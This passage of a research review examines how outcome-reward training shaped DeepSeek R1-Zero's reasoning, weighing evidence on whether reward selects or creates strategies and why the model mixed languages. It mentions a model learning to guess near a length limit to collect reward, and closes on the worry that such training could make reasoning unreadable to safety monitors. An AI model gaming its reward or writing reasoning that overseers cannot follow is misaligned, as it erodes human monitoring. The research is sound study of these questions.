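Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek argue that many short attempts cannot replace long reasoning. They point to GPT-4o, which scores 9.3% on AIME with single answers and only 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a problem right in 10% of attempts and makes the same mistake in 15%, adding votes makes the mistake more likely to be chosen. Separate attempts also can't build on each other, whereas a model that finds a contradiction in a long chain of thought can use it in the next step.

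The comparison makes it unlikely that R1-Zero's long responses are just many short guesses in a row. But GPT-4o is a different model with different training, so the gap between the two doesn't show how much self-correction helps. Long responses also leave room for careful calculation and for splitting a problem into parts. R1-Zero's AIME score also rose a lot when the answer was chosen by a vote across independent attempts, so its checks evidently missed many errors that voting could correct.

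### Reading the text as thought

Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that people interpret these models' outputs in too human a way. Outcome reward also reinforces tangents and dead ends, so he calls it a delusion to think that a model trained this way has learned something about the process. He accepts that the extra text can clearly help a model, but doubts that it gives readers any insight into how the model reached its answer.

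In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 78% of steps were correct when the model went on to comment on them favourably, 66% when it expressed uncertainty and 46% when it commented negatively. So the comments are informative about mistakes. But when the researchers measured how strongly each step influenced later ones inside a model, the results matched the logical links in the text little better than a rule that connects each step to its nearest neighbours. A model's expressed doubts can therefore help identify a wrong step even where the text is a poor guide to the computation behind it.

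## Did the reward create new strategies or select existing ones?

R1-Zero's base model could already produce text questioning its own work, so training at least made an existing behaviour more common. Researchers disagree about whether outcome reward does more than this. Selection means training raises the probability of strategies that the base model already produces often enough for sampling to find them. Creation means the trained model regularly uses a strategy, or solves a problem, that the base model would not reach in any practical number of attempts.

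The definition needs the word "practical" because a language model gives almost every token some probability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Selection and creation therefore differ partly in degree.

### How far selection can go

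Suppose a model checks its work in 2% of its responses. Responses with a check are right 40% of the time, and the rest are right 20% of the time. Now imagine a simplified kind of training that keeps responses in proportion to their success, and then has the model reproduce the resulting mix. Responses with a check survive twice as often as the others, so if *p* is the share of responses with a check, each round doubles its odds:

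$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}}=\frac{0.4}{0.2}\times\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}.$$

| Rounds of training | Responses with a check | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 39.1% |

Someone watching this run would see little change at first, then a rapid spread of checking, and finally almost double the original accuracy. The model never did anything it couldn't do at the start, but to an observer it would seem to have discovered a new strategy.

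A behaviour that starts at a frequency of exactly zero stays there, however many times that frequency is doubled. One that starts in one in a billion responses would need about 30 doublings to reach half of them, and a run the size of R1-Zero's would probably never produce the first instance for the reward to reinforce.

### Testing what the base model can reach

Average accuracy can't separate selection from creation, because both raise it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If a single response is correct with probability *p*, then

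$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only selects existing strategies, the trained model should be ahead with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), and the base model should catch up as the number of attempts *k* grows.

The base model can overtake the trained model when both get many attempts per problem. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model almost always solves the first problem but never the second, so it averages 50%, while the base model averages 99.4%.

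Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by zero RL, many of them from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

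The base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. For two of the problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical responses, meaning that the base model could predict both about equally well. Two problems are a very small sample, but the result fits the pass@k curves.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including GRPO and PPO, and all left average accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap in pass@k either.

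Zeng and colleagues, who trained the SimpleRL-Zoo models, had concluded that zero RL is a genuine enhancement and "not merely reranking". The two groups agree that the training made right answers much more frequent. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that it did not also widen the range of problems these models could solve. The results are weaker evidence about R1-Zero, which was about twenty times larger than the largest model in the comparison. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would change the outcome.

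### Lucky answers

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that right answers could be lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that each model sometimes solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. However, the programming models had already been through other training before reinforcement learning, so that comparison does not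 involve true base models.

In a larger check, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the DAPO project had trained from it. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a response only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. A small reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The base model caught up as before when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 under the stricter measure, even at 1,024 attempts.

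The advantage was much smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. The AIME 2025 result matters most because the competition took place after the base model's training data cutoff. This result suggests that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on hard problems with short numerical answers. But an automatic judge can make mistakes, and the comparison covered only one pair of models.

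Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let *s* be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. With large groups, the average advantage of a sound response is

$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If 10% of responses are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, sound responses average +1.87 and unsound ones −0.21.

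Sound reasoning can be selected in the same way as checking in the earlier example. A reward for correct answers can therefore improve reasoning that nobody grades, but only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time. The reward also selects for sound reasoning imperfectly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

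Other work attributes the lack of new abilities to short training. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL project found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, and suggested that earlier runs had covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration began. But ProRL also reported some loss in pass@k. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagreed with Yue and colleagues in its title.

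### Rewards with no information

The most surprising evidence for selection comes from rewards that could not have taught a model any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on 500 MATH problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
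|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each response had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Other model families did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the reward was based on correct answers, and Llama models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. The effect therefore depended on something in Qwen's pretraining.

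Shao and colleagues identified one likely cause of the accuracy gain under random rewards. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If nothing else had changed, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

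Interventions support this explanation. When the researchers made the model start with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points without training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Rewarding boxed answers stopped helping Qwen when the reward also required no Python in the response. Rewarding wrong answers still helped under that restriction, so code was not the only useful habit that training could bring out.

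Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent drift under random rewards to GRPO's clip function. Without clipping, random rewards should push a habit down as often as up, because GRPO compares each response with its group's average. With a typical clip limit of 0.2, the updates from one batch stop pushing a token once its probability has risen or fallen by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 90%, the limit stops downward pushes at 72% but never stops upward ones, because a rise of a fifth would take the probability to 108%. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely.

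Without clipping, the runs no longer improved consistently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's output is. R1-Zero may have avoided this bias from clipping, since the clipping limit of 10 that DeepSeek used in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage would never stop training from lowering a token's probability.

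### Leaked test questions

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the 500 word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a benchmark newer than both models, Qwen completed none word for word.

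Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen to recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues this from the model's internals, describing particular layers that switch it from reasoning to memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems are also consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, the uninformative and weak rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

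Recall is probably not the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar problems when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers. Part of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the starting point. Qwen's base models do badly with some prompt templates, and Wu and colleagues point out that training can appear to teach mathematics when it only adapts the model to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that many papers understated their models' initial scores, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

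To rule out leaked answers, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. So a reward needs to be informative when the model has no stored answers to recall.

Outside researchers can't search Qwen's pretraining data, so it is hard to rule out that test questions leaked into it. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, offers a better starting point because Ai2 published the model's training text along with RL-Zero, a zero RL setup with data cleaned of test questions. Gains in this setup are much harder to attribute to remembered answers. The setup still can't show that a reasoning style is new, because Olmo 3's mid-training data already contained chains of thought.

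Many reproductions of R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 and reported gains on MATH, so they are weak evidence that the reward produced new reasoning. But R1-Zero's own AIME 2024 score rose by 62 points, about six times the gain from random rewards with Qwen, and the model also did well on a contest too recent to be in its pretraining data.

### Learning when to use a skill

Reward could select an existing habit by making it more common everywhere or by teaching the model to use it at better moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by trying to make base models reason like their trained counterparts without changing the base models' parameters.

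The researchers first sorted sentences from the trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, using patterns in the models' internal states. For each category, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal state. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the trained model processes the same text. If the two models predict different next tokens, the trained model's internal state determines which vector to add; otherwise, the base model continues without steering.

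Four of the nine trained models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project and learned by zero RL. Another four were distilled models from DeepSeek, which learned by imitating R1's outputs. The ninth, QwQ-32B, learned first from demonstrations of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for three of the nine pairs.

| Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Share of the gap closed |
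|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, they steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation can add new ones.

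This is strong evidence that much of the improvement was within the base models' reach. However, the vectors were fitted to the trained model's own next tokens, so they may carry some of what training added as well as what the base model could already do. The average also combines models of different sizes, and for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the hybrids closed only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks. The rest could be new ability or something that a handful of vectors is too crude to reproduce.

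### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek directly compared reinforcement learning with imitation. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of zero RL, and 72.6% when the base model was instead fine-tuned on outputs from R1's training pipeline. The DAPO project later reported about 50% from zero RL on the same base model, still far below the fine-tuned model's score.

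The 32-billion-parameter model was evidently capable of better reasoning than it had learned through its own reinforcement learning. This is what we would expect if reward selects existing strategies, because reinforcement learning can reward only the good solutions a model produces, while imitation can also supply solutions it would almost never write. The comparison is uneven, though, because the examples came from a much larger model that had learned by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had filtered them.

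Yue and colleagues found the same difference in pass@k. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested, but a version trained by zero RL did not. *Olmo 3* reports a similar benefit without direct imitation. Training on pairs of responses, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, improved pass@k on AIME at up to 32 attempts.

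### Zero RL at a trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, reports the largest published test. It applied zero RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters and uses 63 billion for each token, and to a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The first stage of training resembled R1-Zero's. The model wrote 16 responses to each question and earned rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The team raised the maximum response length in steps from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens and used a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to unlikely tokens. To encourage longer responses, the team also summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length.

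The later stages differed from R1-Zero's training. The team took the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model cut what it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions. Two more rounds of reinforcement learning followed, and the last trained the model to work within short, medium or long limits. On AIME 2024, the model scored 89.1% after the first stage and 93.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%.

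Scale made a large difference. The 104-billion-parameter model reached only 71.2% in its own first stage, even with more training steps. When Tang and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on the larger model's solutions, it scored 86.2%. DeepSeek's finding about imitation therefore also holds for a model three times the size of the one DeepSeek tested.

#### Discovery, then sharpening

Tang and colleagues found that during early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase, in which the model becomes able to solve a wider range of problems, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it solves them more reliably. In the run by Yue and colleagues, by contrast, pass@256 fell as training continued.

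The rise in pass@1024 doesn't by itself show that the model invented anything. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 10%. If selection raises the rate to one in 100, pass@1024 rises to almost 100%. Learning to finish responses in the required format could also raise it. Tang and colleagues describe the new patterns as dormant in the base model, and call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound". Their discovery phase could therefore be the selection of strategies that were too rare to appear reliably in 1,024 samples.

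#### The five behaviours

They also report that five behaviours emerged spontaneously in the trillion-parameter model:

- **Anthropomorphism.** The model writes as if it were frustrated, lazy or pleased with itself, with phrases such as "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it".
- **Structured formatting.** It divides a solution into numbered steps with headings.
- **Self-verification.** It substitutes results back into the problem or compares them with known formulas.
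- **Parallel reasoning.** It tries several approaches within one response and compares their results before it answers.
- **Context anxiety.** It breaks off a long solution and guesses, apparently because it is close to the length limit.

Tang and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with responses from the trained model but don't count them before and after training, so it is hard to tell how much of each was new. They trace the humanlike remarks to internet forums in the pretraining data, so the base model had probably learned to write them. Numbered steps are common in textbooks, and the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Other base models already check their work and try again before any reinforcement learning, so self-verification and parallel reasoning are likely candidates for selection too.

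The 104-billion-parameter model structured and verified its solutions only with an extra, hand-designed reward. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that sufficient scale makes such rewards unnecessary. Selection is a simple explanation for why scale would help, since a larger base model may produce these behaviours often enough for the ordinary reward to strengthen them.

Context anxiety is the best candidate for a behaviour the reward taught, because the length limit was part of the training setup. A response that ran out of space received no reward, while one that stopped in time received the format reward and had some chance of being correct. Guessing near the limit therefore raised the expected reward, so the behaviour can be explained without emotion. In the published example, the model must count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It cites "the time I've invested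 and the ambiguity" and guesses 20, although the correct count is 110. The phrase and the guess could both come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning may have added the timing, as in Venhoff and colleagues' account, but a single example that never mentions a token limit can't confirm this.

### Where invention could begin

Selecting existing behaviours can produce a strategy that is new in practice when a solution needs several skills at once. Suppose a hard problem requires three steps, and the model takes each of them 1% of the time, independently. It will complete all three about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 responses will almost never contain a success. If easier problems reward each step separately until the model takes each one half the time, it will complete all three in 12.5% of attempts, and about 88% of groups will contain at least one success for the reward to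 strengthen.

Experiments suggest that by selecting successful responses, reward can train a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) starts with a task that the base model fails in every sampled attempt, which leaves nothing to reinforce. Mixing in easier versions of the task allowed the model to learn the original one as well.

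*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests more directly whether reinforcement learning can combine existing skills. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach one group of models component skills and another group complete tasks, with the same number of examples and equally long reasoning. They then trained both groups on complete tasks by reinforcement learning. The models that had learned component skills did better at every amount of initial data, and needed less than a tenth of the complete-task examples to start combining their skills. Because the component skills came from demonstrations, this is evidence that outcome reward can combine existing skills, but it doesn't show that outcome reward can create new ones.

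Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also suggests that reward can do more than select existing strategies, because training with correct rewards raised the model above what they considered its base model's ceiling. However, they estimated a model's ceiling on MATH from only 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match their trained versions.

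Selection explains R1-Zero's reflective habits well, since DeepSeek-V3-Base already had them. But R1-Zero's training questions ranged widely in difficulty, so it could also have built new solutions to harder problems by combining skills it had practised on easier ones. DeepSeek's accuracy curves can't show whether it did. Finding out would take thousands of samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base on hard problems written after its training data ends, with someone checking the reasoning as well as the answers.

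## Why did R1-Zero mix languages?

Language mixing is the only one of R1-Zero's four best-known behaviours that DeepSeek treated as a defect. Guo and colleagues built R1 partly to stop it. Other researchers have since argued that mixing helps models reason, which would mean that DeepSeek trained away a useful behaviour.

### DeepSeek's explanation

Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. Every reinforcement-learning question was also in Chinese or English, and nothing in the reward favoured staying in one language. The answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number or a formula, which looks the same in both. GRPO gives every token equal credit, so a right answer reinforced a stray English sentence along with the Chinese around it.

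The DeepSeek-R1 paper says only that the training data "might be the cause" of the language mixing, and DeepSeek did not test this by changing the data. This explanation also does not cover how reinforcement learning affected the mixing. There are three hypotheses to compare, each with different predictions.

- **Mixing is useful.** Some ideas may be shorter or clearer in one language, or the model may know more about a topic in one of them. Responses that switch should then succeed more often than other responses to the same question, and preventing switches should cost accuracy even after the model has had time to adapt.
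- **Mixing is harmless drift.** Training changes the model's writing in many small ways, and nothing corrects the ones that don't affect the answer. Preventing switches should then cost nothing.
- **Mixing follows from the training data.** The base model should already mix, and models should switch mainly into the languages they know best.

The data hypothesis is compatible with either of the others, because it is about where the mixing came from, not what made it more or less frequent.

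### How often R1-Zero switched

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Zero and other models 500 MATH problems in both Chinese and English. A program counted the points where the text changed language, ignoring formulas and standard names such as "sin". QwQ-32B-Preview, in the last row, is a reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per Chinese problem | English problems with a switch |
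|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 0.6% |

R1-Zero switched languages on about one in nine Chinese problems and on none of the English ones. The affected responses contained about two switches on average, consistent with the model moving into English once and then back to Chinese. Less than 1% of its text on the Chinese problems was in English.

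On these figures, R1-Zero switched languages less than its base model and about as often as DeepSeek-V3, so reinforcement learning did not make it mix languages more. But the base model's figures are doubtful. Its output often rambled about irrelevant things without stopping, and Li and colleagues disregard its results for that reason.

R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep to one language. This contradicts DeepSeek's description of the two models. Li and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from their sampling method, which always took the most likely next token. If a model has a 5% chance of switching at each of 20 points in a response, it will switch at least once in 64% of responses under ordinary sampling, but never if it always takes the most likely token. R1-Zero may therefore mix languages much more in normal use.

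### DeepSeek's language consistency experiment

DeepSeek's evidence about the effects of language mixing comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not R1-Zero. This much smaller model had already learned from worked examples of reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with a language consistency reward and once without.

Without this reward, the share of text in the target language declined modestly, to no lower than 86%, the bottom of the plot's scale. With the reward, the share stayed stable. The two runs had comparable accuracy on AIME, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward.

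The decline in language consistency shows that mixing can return without demonstrations, since DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language responses out of the worked examples and told DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. But it doesn't show that mixing was useful, because consistency that starts close to 100% has almost no room to rise, so undirected drift would also lower it.

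The small loss in programming is just as ambiguous. Li and colleagues cite the drop in performance under DeepSeek's consistency reward as a hint that mixing languages helps, and so do Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. Both papers came out before DeepSeek published separate results for mathematics and programming. The mathematics score stayed level, which weakens their case.

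A consistency reward can also lower accuracy even when mixing languages doesn't help the model. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong. With the accuracy reward alone, the group has no effect on the model. With the consistency reward added, the group does have an effect if seven responses are entirely in the target language and one is only 90% in it. The rewards differ very little, but GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.033. The mixed response therefore gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven right ones under the accuracy reward. Part of the training then goes toward language consistency instead of correctness, which could slightly lower a programming score.

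### Studies that disagree

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Logic-RL* that language mixing hinders reasoning. Li and colleagues concluded that it can help, and Wang and colleagues found that the best language for reasoning depends on the language of the question. The findings differ partly because the methods did. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both blocked tokens during generation to keep the model within the permitted language or script (such as Latin or Chinese characters), while Xie and colleagues only compared responses.

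| Study | Model | Questions | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, after reinforcement learning | Logic puzzles in English | Responses with and without certain foreign words | Generally lower reward with them |
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | 500 MATH problems in Chinese | Chinese only, against free choice | 5.6 points lower |
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | 118 Chinese college-entrance problems | Chinese only, against free choice | Higher |
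| Wang and colleagues | Three models distilled from R1 | Logic puzzles in English, French or Chinese | Script of the question, against free choice | About the same |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models distilled from R1 | Logic puzzles in Hindi | Latin script only | 44% to 115% higher, in relative terms |

#### Lower scores for mixed responses

Xie and colleagues trained their model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles were all in English, yet Chinese words gradually became more common in the responses. Responses with foreign words earned lower rewards, but this doesn't show that the words did any harm. Each puzzle had between three and seven knights and knaves, and a model may be more likely to use Chinese on the harder puzzles, which it also gets wrong more often.

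The spread of Chinese words is also hard to explain if they were harmful, since outcome reward should make a harmful habit rarer. Drift would explain the spread. Xie and colleagues also suggest that some Chinese tokens may put the model into internal states that are "favorable" under their training.

#### Blocking English

The 5.6-point drop in accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that mixing is useful. It amounts to 28 fewer correct answers out of 500 and is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0017). Their examples also make a benefit plausible. In the middle of a Chinese solution, the model switches to English for "undefined", which is one token in English and two in Chinese, or for a name such as "polynomial long division".

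However, the model had not learned to work under this restriction. It habitually wrote "wait" and "Final Answer" in English even in Chinese solutions, and blocking such habits could disrupt its reasoning even if English had no advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the blocking itself may lower performance. DeepSeek's experiment avoids this problem because the model could adapt during training, and its mathematics score did not fall.

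The model also did well on English questions, where it almost never mixed languages. It solved 92.6% of the MATH problems in English and 90.6% in Chinese, where it mixed freely. On AIME 2024, it scored 53.3% in English and 36.7% in Chinese. But on the Chinese entrance-exam problems it did better in Chinese, and preventing it from using English raised its score further. It seems to reason best in the language it learned the material in, and switching to English seems to help only when that language is English.

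Li and colleagues also tested individual language switches by blocking or forcing one and letting the model finish. On the entrance-exam problems, about 76% of the switches didn't affect whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% did harm. Changing any word in a long solution can alter what follows, so some of these effects may have nothing to do with language. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language would have been a useful control.

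They then trained a small network to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the MATH problems and 2.9 on the entrance-exam problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five random splits of the data. This suggests that well-chosen switches can help a little, and that the model's own choices were not especially good.

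#### Did the reward favour mixing?

Li and colleagues looked for the training effect directly in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was distilled from R1 and then trained further with GRPO by another group. Before this further training, 25% of the model's responses to English problems switched languages. After 1,800 steps, 100% did. At most of the earlier checkpoints, responses that switched scored higher than those that didn't (an average of 0.68 versus 0.44 at step 800), so GRPO would reinforce mixing.

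The usefulness hypothesis predicts this result, but the sample was small. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint's figures probably come from only 64 responses. The pattern also reversed at step 1,200, where only about nine responses had no switch. The two larger distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never switched on English problems, so the result may not extend beyond this small model. Even a reliable association between switching and correct answers would not show that switching caused them.

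#### Why Chinese questions gave different results

Wang and colleagues found no comparable loss when they restricted models to Chinese characters on Chinese puzzles. Their models may have benefited less from switching languages. Li and colleagues found that models distilled from R1 switched on 21% to 24% of Chinese problems, compared with 77% for QwQ-32B-Preview. Knights-and-knaves puzzles also need little technical vocabulary, which is where English seems most likely to help.

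### Mixing, or moving to a stronger language?

The largest effects appear when a model knows the language of the question poorly. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, models mixed most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, they were least accurate when restricted to reasoning in the question's own script. They did much better when restricted to Latin or Chinese script, but allowing both was no better than allowing one, which suggests that mixing is not useful in itself.

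Wang and colleagues also examined the intermediate layers of a 70-billion-parameter model as it worked on Hindi puzzles. For each layer, they read off the token the model would predict if that layer were the last. Latin-script tokens dominated until the final layers, where Hindi script appeared. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its written reasoning. Switching to English may therefore bring the text closer to the form in which the model already processes the problem.

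Reinforcement learning can strengthen this preference. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian in the model's reasoning fell almost to zero as accuracy rose sharply. A language consistency reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose noticeably less. Outcome reward seems to have selected a language here because it worked better, but the model switched from Ukrainian to English rather than mixing the two.

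Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They made models reason in the language of the question by writing the first words of the chain of thought for them. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this raised the share of reasoning in Yoruba from 16% to 97%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 26% to 8%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of the responses probably contained no usable answer. Accuracy hardly changed for English and Chinese, but the model already reasoned mostly in those languages, so there was little mixing to remove.

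*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied about 7,000 responses from 15 models in 18 languages. The models seldom switched languages on English questions. For questions in most other languages, they reasoned mainly in English, although for Arabic, Hindi and Thai they often reasoned mainly in Chinese. This fits the data hypothesis better than the idea that models mix closely related languages, as people might.

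Lin and Jurgens found that the frequency of language switching had no significant effect on accuracy after they allowed for differences between models, languages and questions. Accuracy depended more on whether the words in the other language had the right meaning. In a later set of more than 80,000 responses, which included some from models they had fine-tuned, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers and reasoning mainly in English with right ones. These are only associations, but they count against the idea that switching back and forth is generally a good strategy.

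Models also seem to have trouble with mixed-language text that they did not write. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by about 11% on average when questions mix languages. A model may find its own switches easier to follow, so this is only indirect evidence about R1-Zero.

### The best explanation for R1-Zero

The data hypothesis has the most support. It explains why R1-Zero used the two languages it did, why its base model also switched languages, and why other models tend to switch into the languages they handle best. In Li and colleagues' test, R1-Zero switched on Chinese problems but never on English ones, which also fits the hypothesis because English mathematical terms are common in Chinese technical writing.

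Harmless drift is enough to explain why the mixing persisted. The reward did not penalise it, and in DeepSeek's experiment a smaller model learned to avoid it with no measured loss in mathematics. The argument that mixing helps is strongest when a model is much weaker in one language, as Llama is in Ukrainian. DeepSeek-V3-Base was strong in both Chinese and English, so R1-Zero had less to gain from switching. English technical terms may have helped slightly, but so little of R1-Zero's text was in a second language that mixing is unlikely to explain much of its improvement in mathematics.

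## Does outcome reward make reasoning harder for people to read?

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, but a bilingual reader could still follow it. A more serious worry is that outcome reward could lead a model to write reasoning that nobody can follow, which would leave safety teams with little to monitor. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on how readable its reasoning was, so a chain of thought in invented words would have received the same reward as one in plain English if both ended in the right answer.

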